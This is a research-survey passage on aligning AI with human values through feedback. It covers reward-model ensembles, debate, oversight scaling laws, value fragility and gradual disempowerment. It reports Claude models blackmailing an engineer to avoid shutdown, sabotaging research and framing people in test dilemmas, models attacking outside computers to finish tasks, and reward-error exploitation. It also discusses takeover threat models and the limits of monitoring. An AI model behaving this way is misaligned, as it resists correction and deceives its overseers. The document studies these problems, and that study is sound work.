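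Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a gold model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done. In some experiments they also made a quarter of the labels wrong. Pessimism almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n selection. Combined with a small KL penalty, it did the same in reinforcement learning without reducing performance.

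Pessimism protects against an error only if the reward models disagree about it. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that using a group of reward models reduces the exploitation of errors but doesn't end it, because models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes. If most contractors like the excuse about "high demand", every model in the group will score it highly, so the pessimistic reward will also be high.

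Another option is to keep collecting feedback after deployment and revise the objective as new situations arise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof suggests that this can work if the revisions come often enough. But an agent may have to act before anyone has judged a new situation, and some actions can't be undone. For example, if an agent ships faulty buckles and the first feedback on that decision comes after a crash, the feedback can help only later customers.

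Continued feedback also takes people's time. If the agent handles 200 orders a night and asks about one in 50, it wakes the owner four times a night. If it asks about one in 1,000, it wakes the owner once every five nights on average, but it must choose the right order to ask about. That choice depends on the same understanding of the owner's wants that the question was meant to improve.

Developers could save people's time by having AI judges supply most of the new feedback. Yang and colleagues warn that systems and their evaluators may then adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines. Continued feedback from users may also reflect tastes that the assistant itself has changed, as happened with the toy news assistant.

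### Teaching reasons instead of cases

These methods give a system no guidance on the faulty seats beyond hesitating or asking. A system that had learned *why* people object to misleading a customer about a late parcel might work out for itself that a reassuring note about a faulty buckle is worse.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this after Anthropic found that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the harmlessness training for these models had used conversations with a user, but in the tests they acted as agents with tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the training didn't cover such situations, so the models drew on what they had learned about AI from other text, including science fiction. In line with this, Claude misbehaved more often when the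 AI in the scenario had a different name.

The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
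| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and more reasoning about values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows make the best comparison. The AI in the examples behaved well in both, but training worked much better when its answers explained the values behind its behaviour. The researchers also tried choosing examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, and this worked even worse than keeping the ones with good behaviour. They think the preference model judged appropriate behaviour poorly in such situations, which would be direct evidence that a learned judge can fail in unfamiliar situations.

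The result for advice is more surprising, because a conversation about someone else's dilemma is unlike a test in which Claude has to act. The copy trained on advice also did best in a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like the test, almost never used blackmail but still misbehaved more often than later models in situations very different from the test.

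Training on the advice answers helped little unless Claude first rewrote them to fit its constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The quality of the reasoning in the answers therefore mattered more than the form of the conversation. The rewriting also means that the system learned Anthropic's written principles as Claude interpreted them, so the result shows that principles can carry over to new situations, but not that people want these principles.

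In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers report that such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI had less success with a similar idea. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early experiments in which researchers trained a model on documents about either aligned or misaligned AI. The documents about misaligned AI made behaviour worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests of chat and agents, the kind of document made little difference. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it is unclear why their results differ.

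Lindsey (2026), who studies what happens inside models at Anthropic, describes the broader record less favourably. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* found the same fault in training on dilemmas like the test. The best methods in that study may be exceptions, but the evidence for them comes from fictional dilemmas and automated audits. Anthropic concedes, in separate work on having AI agents improve alignment training, that such audits are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

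Lindsey also notes that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues trained on the explanations a model gives users, with its private reasoning turned off. A model could learn to give admirable explanations while something else determined what it did. The small models in an earlier experiment did something similar when they worked out the right answer and then chose option A.

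People can also give reasons for their comparisons. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had users compare short clips of a simulated racing car and indicate whether safety was the reason for their choice. In one version of the method, an ordinary preference trains the reward model towards a 75% probability that the chosen clip is preferred, which corresponds to a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. A preference based on safety sets the target at 100%. No finite gap reaches that target, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

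This helps with a weakness of ordinary comparisons, which show that one option is better but not how much it matters. In tests with real users, the reasons could make driving significantly safer, though sometimes slower or less safe in other ways. Users also drove the car in a learned simulator, which let them produce crashes safely for the reward model to learn from. But somebody had to put grass, potholes and collisions on the list of possible reasons, and a designer who forgot about a hazard, as Alice forgot about lava, would leave it off.

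A system can also try to infer the reason from what people do. In *GIFT* (2026), Amin, Dennler and Bobu used a language model to identify a person's likely intent by comparing their demonstrations with ordinary robot movements. If someone packs a paintbrush in a bag, the intent might be "pack art supplies". When the robot later encounters modelling clay, the language model matches it to the paintbrush because both serve that intent, and the robot reuses the reward it learned for paintbrushes.

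Methods that match objects by appearance confused the paintbrush with a dish scrubber, and methods that match them by name confused it with a toothbrush. Across four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, GIFT was better than these methods at predicting which of two robot movements a person would prefer. It beat the next-best method by about 7% on the two simpler tasks and 20% on the two harder ones. It also beat a language model that matched objects without first stating an intent, so stating the intent helped.

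However, the researchers had decided in advance what the correct intents were. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may choose too broad or too narrow an intent, and that GIFT doesn't yet hold back when it is unsure. The car-seat agent's past work fits both "get orders out on time" and "get safe seats to customers on time". Depending on which intent it picked, GIFT would either treat the faulty seats as ordinary orders or leave them out. Inverse reward design would treat the same seats as unfamiliar and avoid them. An agent needs some way to tell which cases are too new for its old lessons, because always applying them will sometimes lead to dangerous mistakes, such as driving into lava, and never applying them to new cases will make it of little use. None of these trials provides a general way to tell which cases are too new.

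### Helping people to judge

*Scalable oversight* means helping people judge work they couldn't judge reliably unaided. The simplest form is a critique. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had a language model point out possible flaws in summaries, and people who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws. A critique helps most when a flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm, such as a date that doesn't match the original text.

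In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had people answer questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read and quote. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with no help.

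Some of that improvement must come from the quotations rather than the argument between the debaters. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues made a better comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), with people as the debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But in an experiment by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), a single round of opposing arguments did not make people more accurate on hard reading questions.

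The judges in these experiments lacked information, but they could have understood the story if allowed to read it. An accurate quotation from a proof helps less if the judge can't follow the proof. Conitzer, in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, compares asking people about a far more capable system's decisions to asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a view about dinner, but even after the move it won't understand what the alternative was.

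Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as this gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer must catch or outargue a stronger opponent. They measured strength in Elo points, which are used to rank chess players; a player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten games out of eleven. They also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Across a gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed in 51.7% of debates, but only 13.5% of games of Mafia (a game of hidden traitors), 10.0% of attempts to find a hidden flaw in code and 9.4% of simulated war games.

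The players were all AI models, so these figures don't predict how people would do. They do show that success depends heavily on the task, and that a method can work well in debates about answers but badly at finding sabotage. The post *Returning to ARC* similarly predicts that monitoring methods will break down once people given untrusted advice can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. It calls it plausible that all such methods will fail before AI is broadly superhuman.

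Weak-to-strong training relies on the stronger model to generalise past its supervisor's mistakes. The results described earlier, in which students usually beat their teachers on unfamiliar preference data, are mildly encouraging. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a strong model on a weak model's labels. On ordinary language tasks, this typically recovered about half of the difference in performance between the weak model and the same strong model trained on correct labels. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, it recovered only about a tenth. This may be because a strong model has already learned a lot about grammar and logic, whereas the preferences of a particular group of raters are harder to work out without good examples.

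All these trials used questions with an answer key, because the researchers needed one to tell whether the help had worked. For the faulty buckles, a debate could help the owner decide whether the manufacturer's warning is genuine, how many seats it affects and how often such a buckle opens in a crash, all of which have correct answers. No answer key exists for how much risk to a child would justify making a hundred families wait. The three psychiatrists who disagreed about chatbot reminders weren't missing a fact that a critic could have pointed out. A debate might have helped them notice the disagreement, and public deliberation might have produced a rule they could all accept, but neither could have shown that one of them was correct.

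Help with facts often changes what people want, and usually should. The nurse who was ready to resign after a bad shift might decide to stay after reading a clear statement of the pension. Arguments about values can also raise points a person would be glad to have considered. But AI systems can already out-persuade champion debaters, and in a dispute about values nobody can check whether the more persuasive side was right. Two models could establish what the pension is worth and how much night work raises the risk of heart disease. If they then argued about how much of that risk a parent should accept for a daughter's education, the nurse might end up with a firm answer that depended mostly on which model argued better.

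## Arguments about systems that act on a whole civilisation

If AI systems help to decide how a whole civilisation lives, their mistakes may be irreversible, and there may be nobody outside that civilisation to notice them. By contrast, a nurse who resigns on bad advice can usually find another job, and a friend may spot the mistake in time. No experiment reaches the scale of a civilisation, so the case for worrying about such mistakes rests on arguments.

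Scale can change the pattern of mistakes without changing their average number. Suppose a manufacturer emails 1,000 shops about a faulty buckle on its seats. If each owner independently has a 1% chance of misreading the email, about ten shops will ship the seats and the rest can raise the alarm. If the shops instead use copies of one agent with the same 1% chance of error, and every copy reads the email the same way, the average is still ten. But there is a 99% chance that no shop ships the seats, and a 1% chance that every shop does and nobody raises the alarm. Real copies work from different instructions and records, so they don't always make the same mistakes, but they have far more in common than 1,000 shopkeepers do.

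A system that advises most of the population influences the opinions of the people who rate it. Its largest decisions, such as how to write a constitution for another planet, are also the furthest from anything raters have judged.

### What a small error costs

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals inherit human morals reliably and in detail. Yudkowsky imagines minds that have almost all human values but each lack one. A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. A mind that values feelings, but not whether they are about anything real, feels that it has helped a friend without helping anyone. A mind that doesn't value experience makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible.

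The argument has four premises: (1) people care about several different things; (2) losing some of these completely would make the rest nearly worthless; (3) a powerful system will sacrifice whatever its goal leaves out; and (4) a goal learned from people will leave something out. Yudkowsky's examples support the second premise well, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a version of the third for goods that compete for the same resources. The fourth is less secure, because a learned goal may include every value but give some the wrong weight. Yudkowsky's examples don't show how much would be lost if a weight were slightly wrong.

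Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, suggests that slight errors could lose much of the future's value too. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at peace, with nature restored and hardly any suffering. Such a society might still treat digital minds as property, or ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural. Moorhouse and MacAskill propose that the value of a future may be the product of many such factors, so that doing badly on one would greatly reduce the total.

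The table compares this with two other ways of combining ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Scores on the ten factors | Average | Product | Tenth root of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.1 | 0.79 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The product of the ten factors and its tenth root always rank futures in the same order, and both fall to zero if any factor does. But a future that scores 90% on every factor is nearly as good as the best one by the tenth root, and only about a third as good by the product. People can't show which measure is right by comparing futures that are certain, however many comparisons they make.

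Asking people about gambles could test whether they value a future as the product of its factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. A future is then worth 0.35 if it is as good as a 35% chance of the best future and a 65% chance of extinction. So anyone who accepts the product should prefer a coin toss between the best future and extinction to a guaranteed 0.9 on every factor. Most people would presumably refuse the coin toss, which is some evidence that they don't value futures this way. But people's intuitions about gambles on this scale may be no more reliable than their valuations of oiled birds.

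The model also depends on how the factors vary. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw each one independently, with every score between 0 and 1 equally likely. With five factors, the best feasible future scores about 0.48, and one that beats three quarters of the others scores 0.034. Only about 1.5% of futures reach half of the best feasible value. But a society that is careful about digital minds is probably careful about other things too. If all five factors always had the same score, about 13% of futures would reach half of the best feasible value. Both figures are illustrative, because nobody knows how many factors there are or how strongly they are correlated.

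The values of some goods seem to multiply together, so a severe lack of one reduces what the others contribute. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a person with good health, money and friends but severe depression may have a life closer to average than to excellent. Similarly, a world of happy, identical clones might be much worse than its happiness suggests.

Other goods seem to add up, in which case a system with mostly alien goals could still leave people a good future. *On the fragility of values*, a forum post, makes this point about a system that maximises the sum of human values and something else. Suppose the system gets 1 point for each star system it turns into paperclips, plus 1,000 points if human civilisation flourishes. If people need only one star system, the system loses 1 point by leaving it to them and gains 1,000. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once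 someone has defined them correctly, but that their definition is fragile. If the extra points go to anything that *looks like* flourishing, the system will build whatever meets that description and uses the fewest resources.

People would also disagree about whether one flourishing star system is a good result. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, one star system achieves almost none of the value possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society across the whole Milky Way would achieve only about a 20-billionth of that value. On this view, a 0.001% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

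Many people will reject that gamble and conclude that value has an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a great future may still be hard to reach if value has a limit. Suppose *x* flourishing star systems are worth *x*/(*x* + 1), so that one is worth 0.5 and no number is worth more than 1. Suppose also that star systems with suffering subtract value by the same formula. A civilisation that fills 10²² star systems, with suffering in one of them, is then worth about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, no more than a single flourishing star system.

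Subtracting the suffering *before* applying the formula gives almost 1. But under this rule, if vast amounts of happiness and misery cancel out exactly, adding one happy star system raises the value of the whole from 0 to 0.5, which also seems wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a nearly ideal future is easy to reach only under a narrow group of moral views. They show that these views have awkward implications, but so does their own conclusion, which favours a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction over many guaranteed futures that seem wonderful.

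*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out another fault in the product. If every factor is between 0 and 1, the result can never represent a future worse than extinction, although such futures are easy to imagine. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix the model, because two bad features would multiply into a good one. In a *Better Futures discussion thread*, Moorhouse also warns against assuming that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value must be barren. Today's world might also achieve only a tiny fraction of that value, even with its suffering removed.

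Such losses might leave nobody discontented, which is Moorhouse and MacAskill's most important point for human feedback. People could design themselves or their children to be delighted with mediocre lives, and a system that collected ratings would then receive excellent ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that even the victims of slavery and of women's subordination in past societies didn't always see that these practices were wrong.

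### A failure that nobody can rehearse

*What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026), part of an introduction to alignment, uses the term *distributional leap* for the change from situations in which an AI system couldn't take over the world to ones in which it could. The worry about this leap can be set out in five steps:

1. Developers can safely test a system only where it can't do permanent harm.
2. A system with real power has options that these tests didn't contain.
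3. Good behaviour in the tests fits many different goals, some of which would be disastrous with those options.
4. If a permanent failure happens, nobody can correct it afterwards.
5. Developers therefore have to predict correctly how the system will behave before they see it in the situation that matters most.

Test results support statistical conclusions only about new cases of the same kind as the tests. If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about three in 10,000 such cases. The CoinRun agent could have passed any number of levels with the coin at the far right without showing that it would go to a coin placed elsewhere.

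The introduction also gives a reason to expect a bad goal. In a chatbot that learns to predict human ratings, a rule that favours whatever the *user* believes is about as simple as honesty and predicts ratings better, much as in the theorem about evaluation simulators. However, this imagined chatbot's rating predictor learns from scratch. Current language models first learn from a huge amount of human writing, and the introduction acknowledges that this probably helps explain why they are mostly nice.

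Developers could challenge the first step by staging a fake opportunity to seize power and watching what the system does. The test is useful only if the system believes the opportunity is real, and newer Claude models have more often said that they were being tested.

The leap may also be smaller than the argument suggests. Carlsmith, in the eighth essay of *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, argues that developers could finish making a system more capable while it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly before giving it more freedom. Only its options would then be new. He also thinks that current models have behaved reasonably well on inputs unlike their training data, and that anyone who counts the bad surprises as evidence should count the good ones too.

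Even a system with the wrong goal might not try to take over. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals, but points out that someone can want money and still not rob a bank, even if they could get away with it. A pessimist also has to show that the system would care so little about the consequences that it would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goal. Tests in which models attacked strangers' computers to finish a narrow task are slight evidence of such indifference, though those attacks fall far short of a global catastrophe.

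Feedback after deployment can correct many mistakes, but not irreversible actions or a system's habit of avoiding certain situations. It also fails where no feedback would distinguish a right goal from a wrong one. For example, one system might care about suffering in any mind and another only about suffering in humans. People might rate the two identically for years, until someone asks each whether to run a billion digital workers. The systems would then disagree, and people couldn't tell which was right by observing the outcome, because nobody knows how to tell from the outside whether a program suffers.

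Engineers have succeeded before at things they couldn't fully rehearse. Apollo 10 descended to about 15 kilometres above the Moon and turned back, and the first landing came two months later. The engineers could trust a theory of gravity that works the same way at 15 kilometres as at the surface. Nobody has a comparable theory of how learned goals carry over to new situations. The argument therefore shows that tests can't guarantee safety, but not that failure is likely. Any estimate of the likelihood of failure depends on how well one expects good behaviour to generalise, and experiments on generalisation have had mixed results.

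### Losing influence without any sudden failure

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system ever seizes power and everyone's assistant does what they ask. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute in nearly all these roles, each institution has a reason to adopt it, and those that refuse may fall behind. An institution that no longer needs people loses little by ignoring them. When people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder to defend their influence in others, since people with no economic power find it harder to change the law.

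For example, a government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages would lose 40% of a month's revenue if a general strike halved wages for that month, so it would have to negotiate. If automated companies paid most of the tax and wages supplied only 5%, the same strike would cost the government 2.5%, and it could wait for the strike to end.

In this scenario, every reward model could be accurate, and people could rate their assistants honestly and get exactly the help they want, yet have less and less influence over decisions about land, taxes and policing. The Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied put people's own judgement at risk, but here people could lose influence even if their judgement remained sound.

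One objection is that people will own the AI systems and collect the profits. Rob Wiblin put this to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, in an interview. Duvenaud thinks competition would produce a race to the bottom even if everyone had a personal AI that was perfectly aligned with them. Ownership also depends on courts and legislatures continuing to protect it, which they have less reason to do as owners lose influence.

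*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* gives another reason why personal assistants may not be enough, which is that states and companies are agents too. As an illustration, it supposes that individuals hold 60% of the power to act in today's world, and companies and states 20% each. If AI doubles what individuals can do but makes companies and states ten times as effective, the individuals' share falls to about 23%, even though each person can do more than before. If AI makes everyone more effective by the same factor, the shares don't change. The argument therefore needs evidence that large organisations will gain more from AI than individuals do, which is plausible, since they can pay for more of it.

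Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such scenarios leave out politics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that they include only feedback that makes the decline worse, as if nobody would organise to oppose it. People who expect to lose their influence may fight, and the expectation alone could cause upheaval long before the technology does, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. This is a good criticism of any forecast of a smooth decline, but it is weaker as reassurance. Strikes and boycotts work best when someone needs the people taking part, so opposition would have to succeed early, while people still have labour or spending to withhold.

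*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is also sceptical, and suggests that society could deal with such problems as they emerge. It adds that handing decisions to AI might be good if the AI is aligned, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether today's institutions serve people well enough. If they don't, there is less for AI to erode, but people also have weaker means of correcting problems.

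Depending on a system is also different from being unable to take back control. A patient under anaesthetic has no say during an operation but normally regains it afterwards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. A country that lets AI draft its laws may not have lost control permanently if enough people still understand the laws and can vote the system out. Kulveit and colleagues give a plausible account of how human influence could decline, but there is much less support for the further claim that people couldn't recover it.

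### Asking less of the system

Developers might avoid some of these problems by never building a system that needs a complete account of human values. Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that a world optimised very hard for slightly wrong values would be nearly worthless, but he denies that a system designed to follow instructions safely must therefore fail. Such a system needs to reject options like lying to its overseers or resisting shutdown, but it doesn't need values good enough for ruling the universe.

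Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats. An image classifier can represent cats in a strange, inhuman way and still label almost every new photograph correctly. Using the same classifier to find the *most* cat-like image possible would be riskier, because a search for the extreme would find whatever is odd about that representation. He thinks refusing to take over is more like labelling photographs. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action available.

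Carlsmith gives the example of a system that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. This system will mislead people in a new situation only if the two concepts differ there. Two people can also have slightly different ideas of honesty and both be trustworthy in a crisis. Carlsmith notes that researchers have argued for the fragility of value, but he hasn't seen a similar argument that slightly wrong reasons for *obedience* lead to catastrophe.

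The comparison with photographs works less well for a system that searches hard for a way to succeed. Suppose a prohibition misses one in every 10,000 dangerous plans. An agent that considers ten dangerous plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one that gets through. An agent that considers a million will find about 100, and if dangerous plans also make more money, it will probably choose one of them. Carlsmith recognises this problem, which alignment researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor". He proposes limiting the system's options as well as its motives, and he is most optimistic about systems of intermediate ability, which people can still check and restrain. He hopes such systems will do much of the research needed to make later ones safe. He says it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in a system much more capable than people.

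Yudkowsky has also changed his emphasis. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, doesn't rely heavily on the old thesis about fragile value. He now thinks current methods are too crude to produce a system that shares all human values but one. He expects a system to learn some things roughly right in training, then pursue extreme versions of them that look nothing like what its developers hoped for. If he is right, the calculation with ten factors at 0.9 matters less than how a system's goals generalise.

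Many useful tasks don't require a theory of value. A system with a fixed budget and stopping date can search for a compound that blocks a particular protein without being told how many people should exist. Marklund and colleagues' theorem about consequentialist objectives doesn't cover a system that stops once its result is good enough. Some customers will want more, such as an agent that builds a business over ten years. Carlsmith concedes that such agents will have some reason to seek power, though he sees little commercial demand for agents that plan for the whole future of the universe.

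Bounded tasks can still add up to something that nobody chose. The decline in human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen entirely through such tasks, with every customer satisfied with what they ordered. One company automates its payroll, one ministry automates its correspondence, and nobody gives instructions about how much influence people should keep.

### Moving in steps and putting off the largest choices

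Gradual deployment can turn unfamiliar situations into familiar ones. A developer might let an agent draft emails for a year, then let it send them, then let it handle refunds, and collect feedback at each stage before starting the next. This works best when mistakes show up quickly. OpenAI noticed within days that its GPT-4o update was flattering people, and could restore the old version.

Human feedback is harder to rely on when harms appear slowly. Suppose an AI tutor raises children's marks but makes them less curious, and the loss of curiosity becomes clear only 15 years later, when they are adults. If the developer releases a new model every six months, it will have released 30 versions of the tutor before anyone has the feedback needed to correct the first. The developer could release models more slowly, but if it waited 15 years between them, it would soon lose its customers unless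 its competitors had to wait too.

The most ambitious reply is to postpone the largest choices until people understand them better. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill recommends working towards "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself to a nearly ideal future, instead of choosing the ideal now. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition has a similar rule of keeping options open when people's later views are unpredictable. For the planetary constitution, this might mean a short provisional charter that expires after 20 years and lets the settlers write the next one.

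Postponing decisions requires much less from human feedback. People who disagree completely about what to do with other star systems can still agree that letting one company claim them all would be hard to undo. Whether it would be is partly a question of fact, which an AI system could help answer without knowing what anyone ultimately wants.

But someone still has to recognise the large choices, and some will look small. Towns might replace the clerks who run their land registries with an AI system, one town at a time. Each town could hire its clerks back the next year, so no single decision would look irreversible. After 30 years, though, the last people who knew how to run a registry would have retired. An agent that had learned from feedback to refer "major" decisions to people would probably not have referred any of these, because raters would have seen each one as routine office work.

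Values also affect what counts as reversible. If digital minds have no moral standing, a company can create a billion of them and delete them later, and the only loss is the electricity used. If they do have moral standing, deleting them may be killing, and the company made its irreversible choice when it switched them on. An agent needs to know which of these is true to apply a rule against irreversible actions, and the rule itself doesn't provide the answer.

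Waiting sometimes has large consequences too. If a drug that doubled the human lifespan were ready, and its release were delayed ten years to study its effects on society, many people would die who could otherwise have lived for decades. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that there is often no safe option that is acceptable under most reasonable moral views. Leaving distant star systems empty, for example, would be a triumph to some environmentalists but an enormous waste to people who want as many flourishing lives as possible.

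Finally, everyone capable of acting has to wait. Suppose ten governments agree to leave other star systems unclaimed for a century, and an eleventh launches probes to claim them. By holding back, the ten have helped to decide who gets the stars. They could prevent this with a body powerful enough to stop any launch. But *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which models relations between people and much more capable AI, argues that binding institutions "move the alignment question to the enforcer". If the enforcer is an AI system, people have to trust the goals it learned from their feedback. If a small group controls the enforcer, everyone else depends on how much that group cares about them, and may have no way to replace the group before the century is over.
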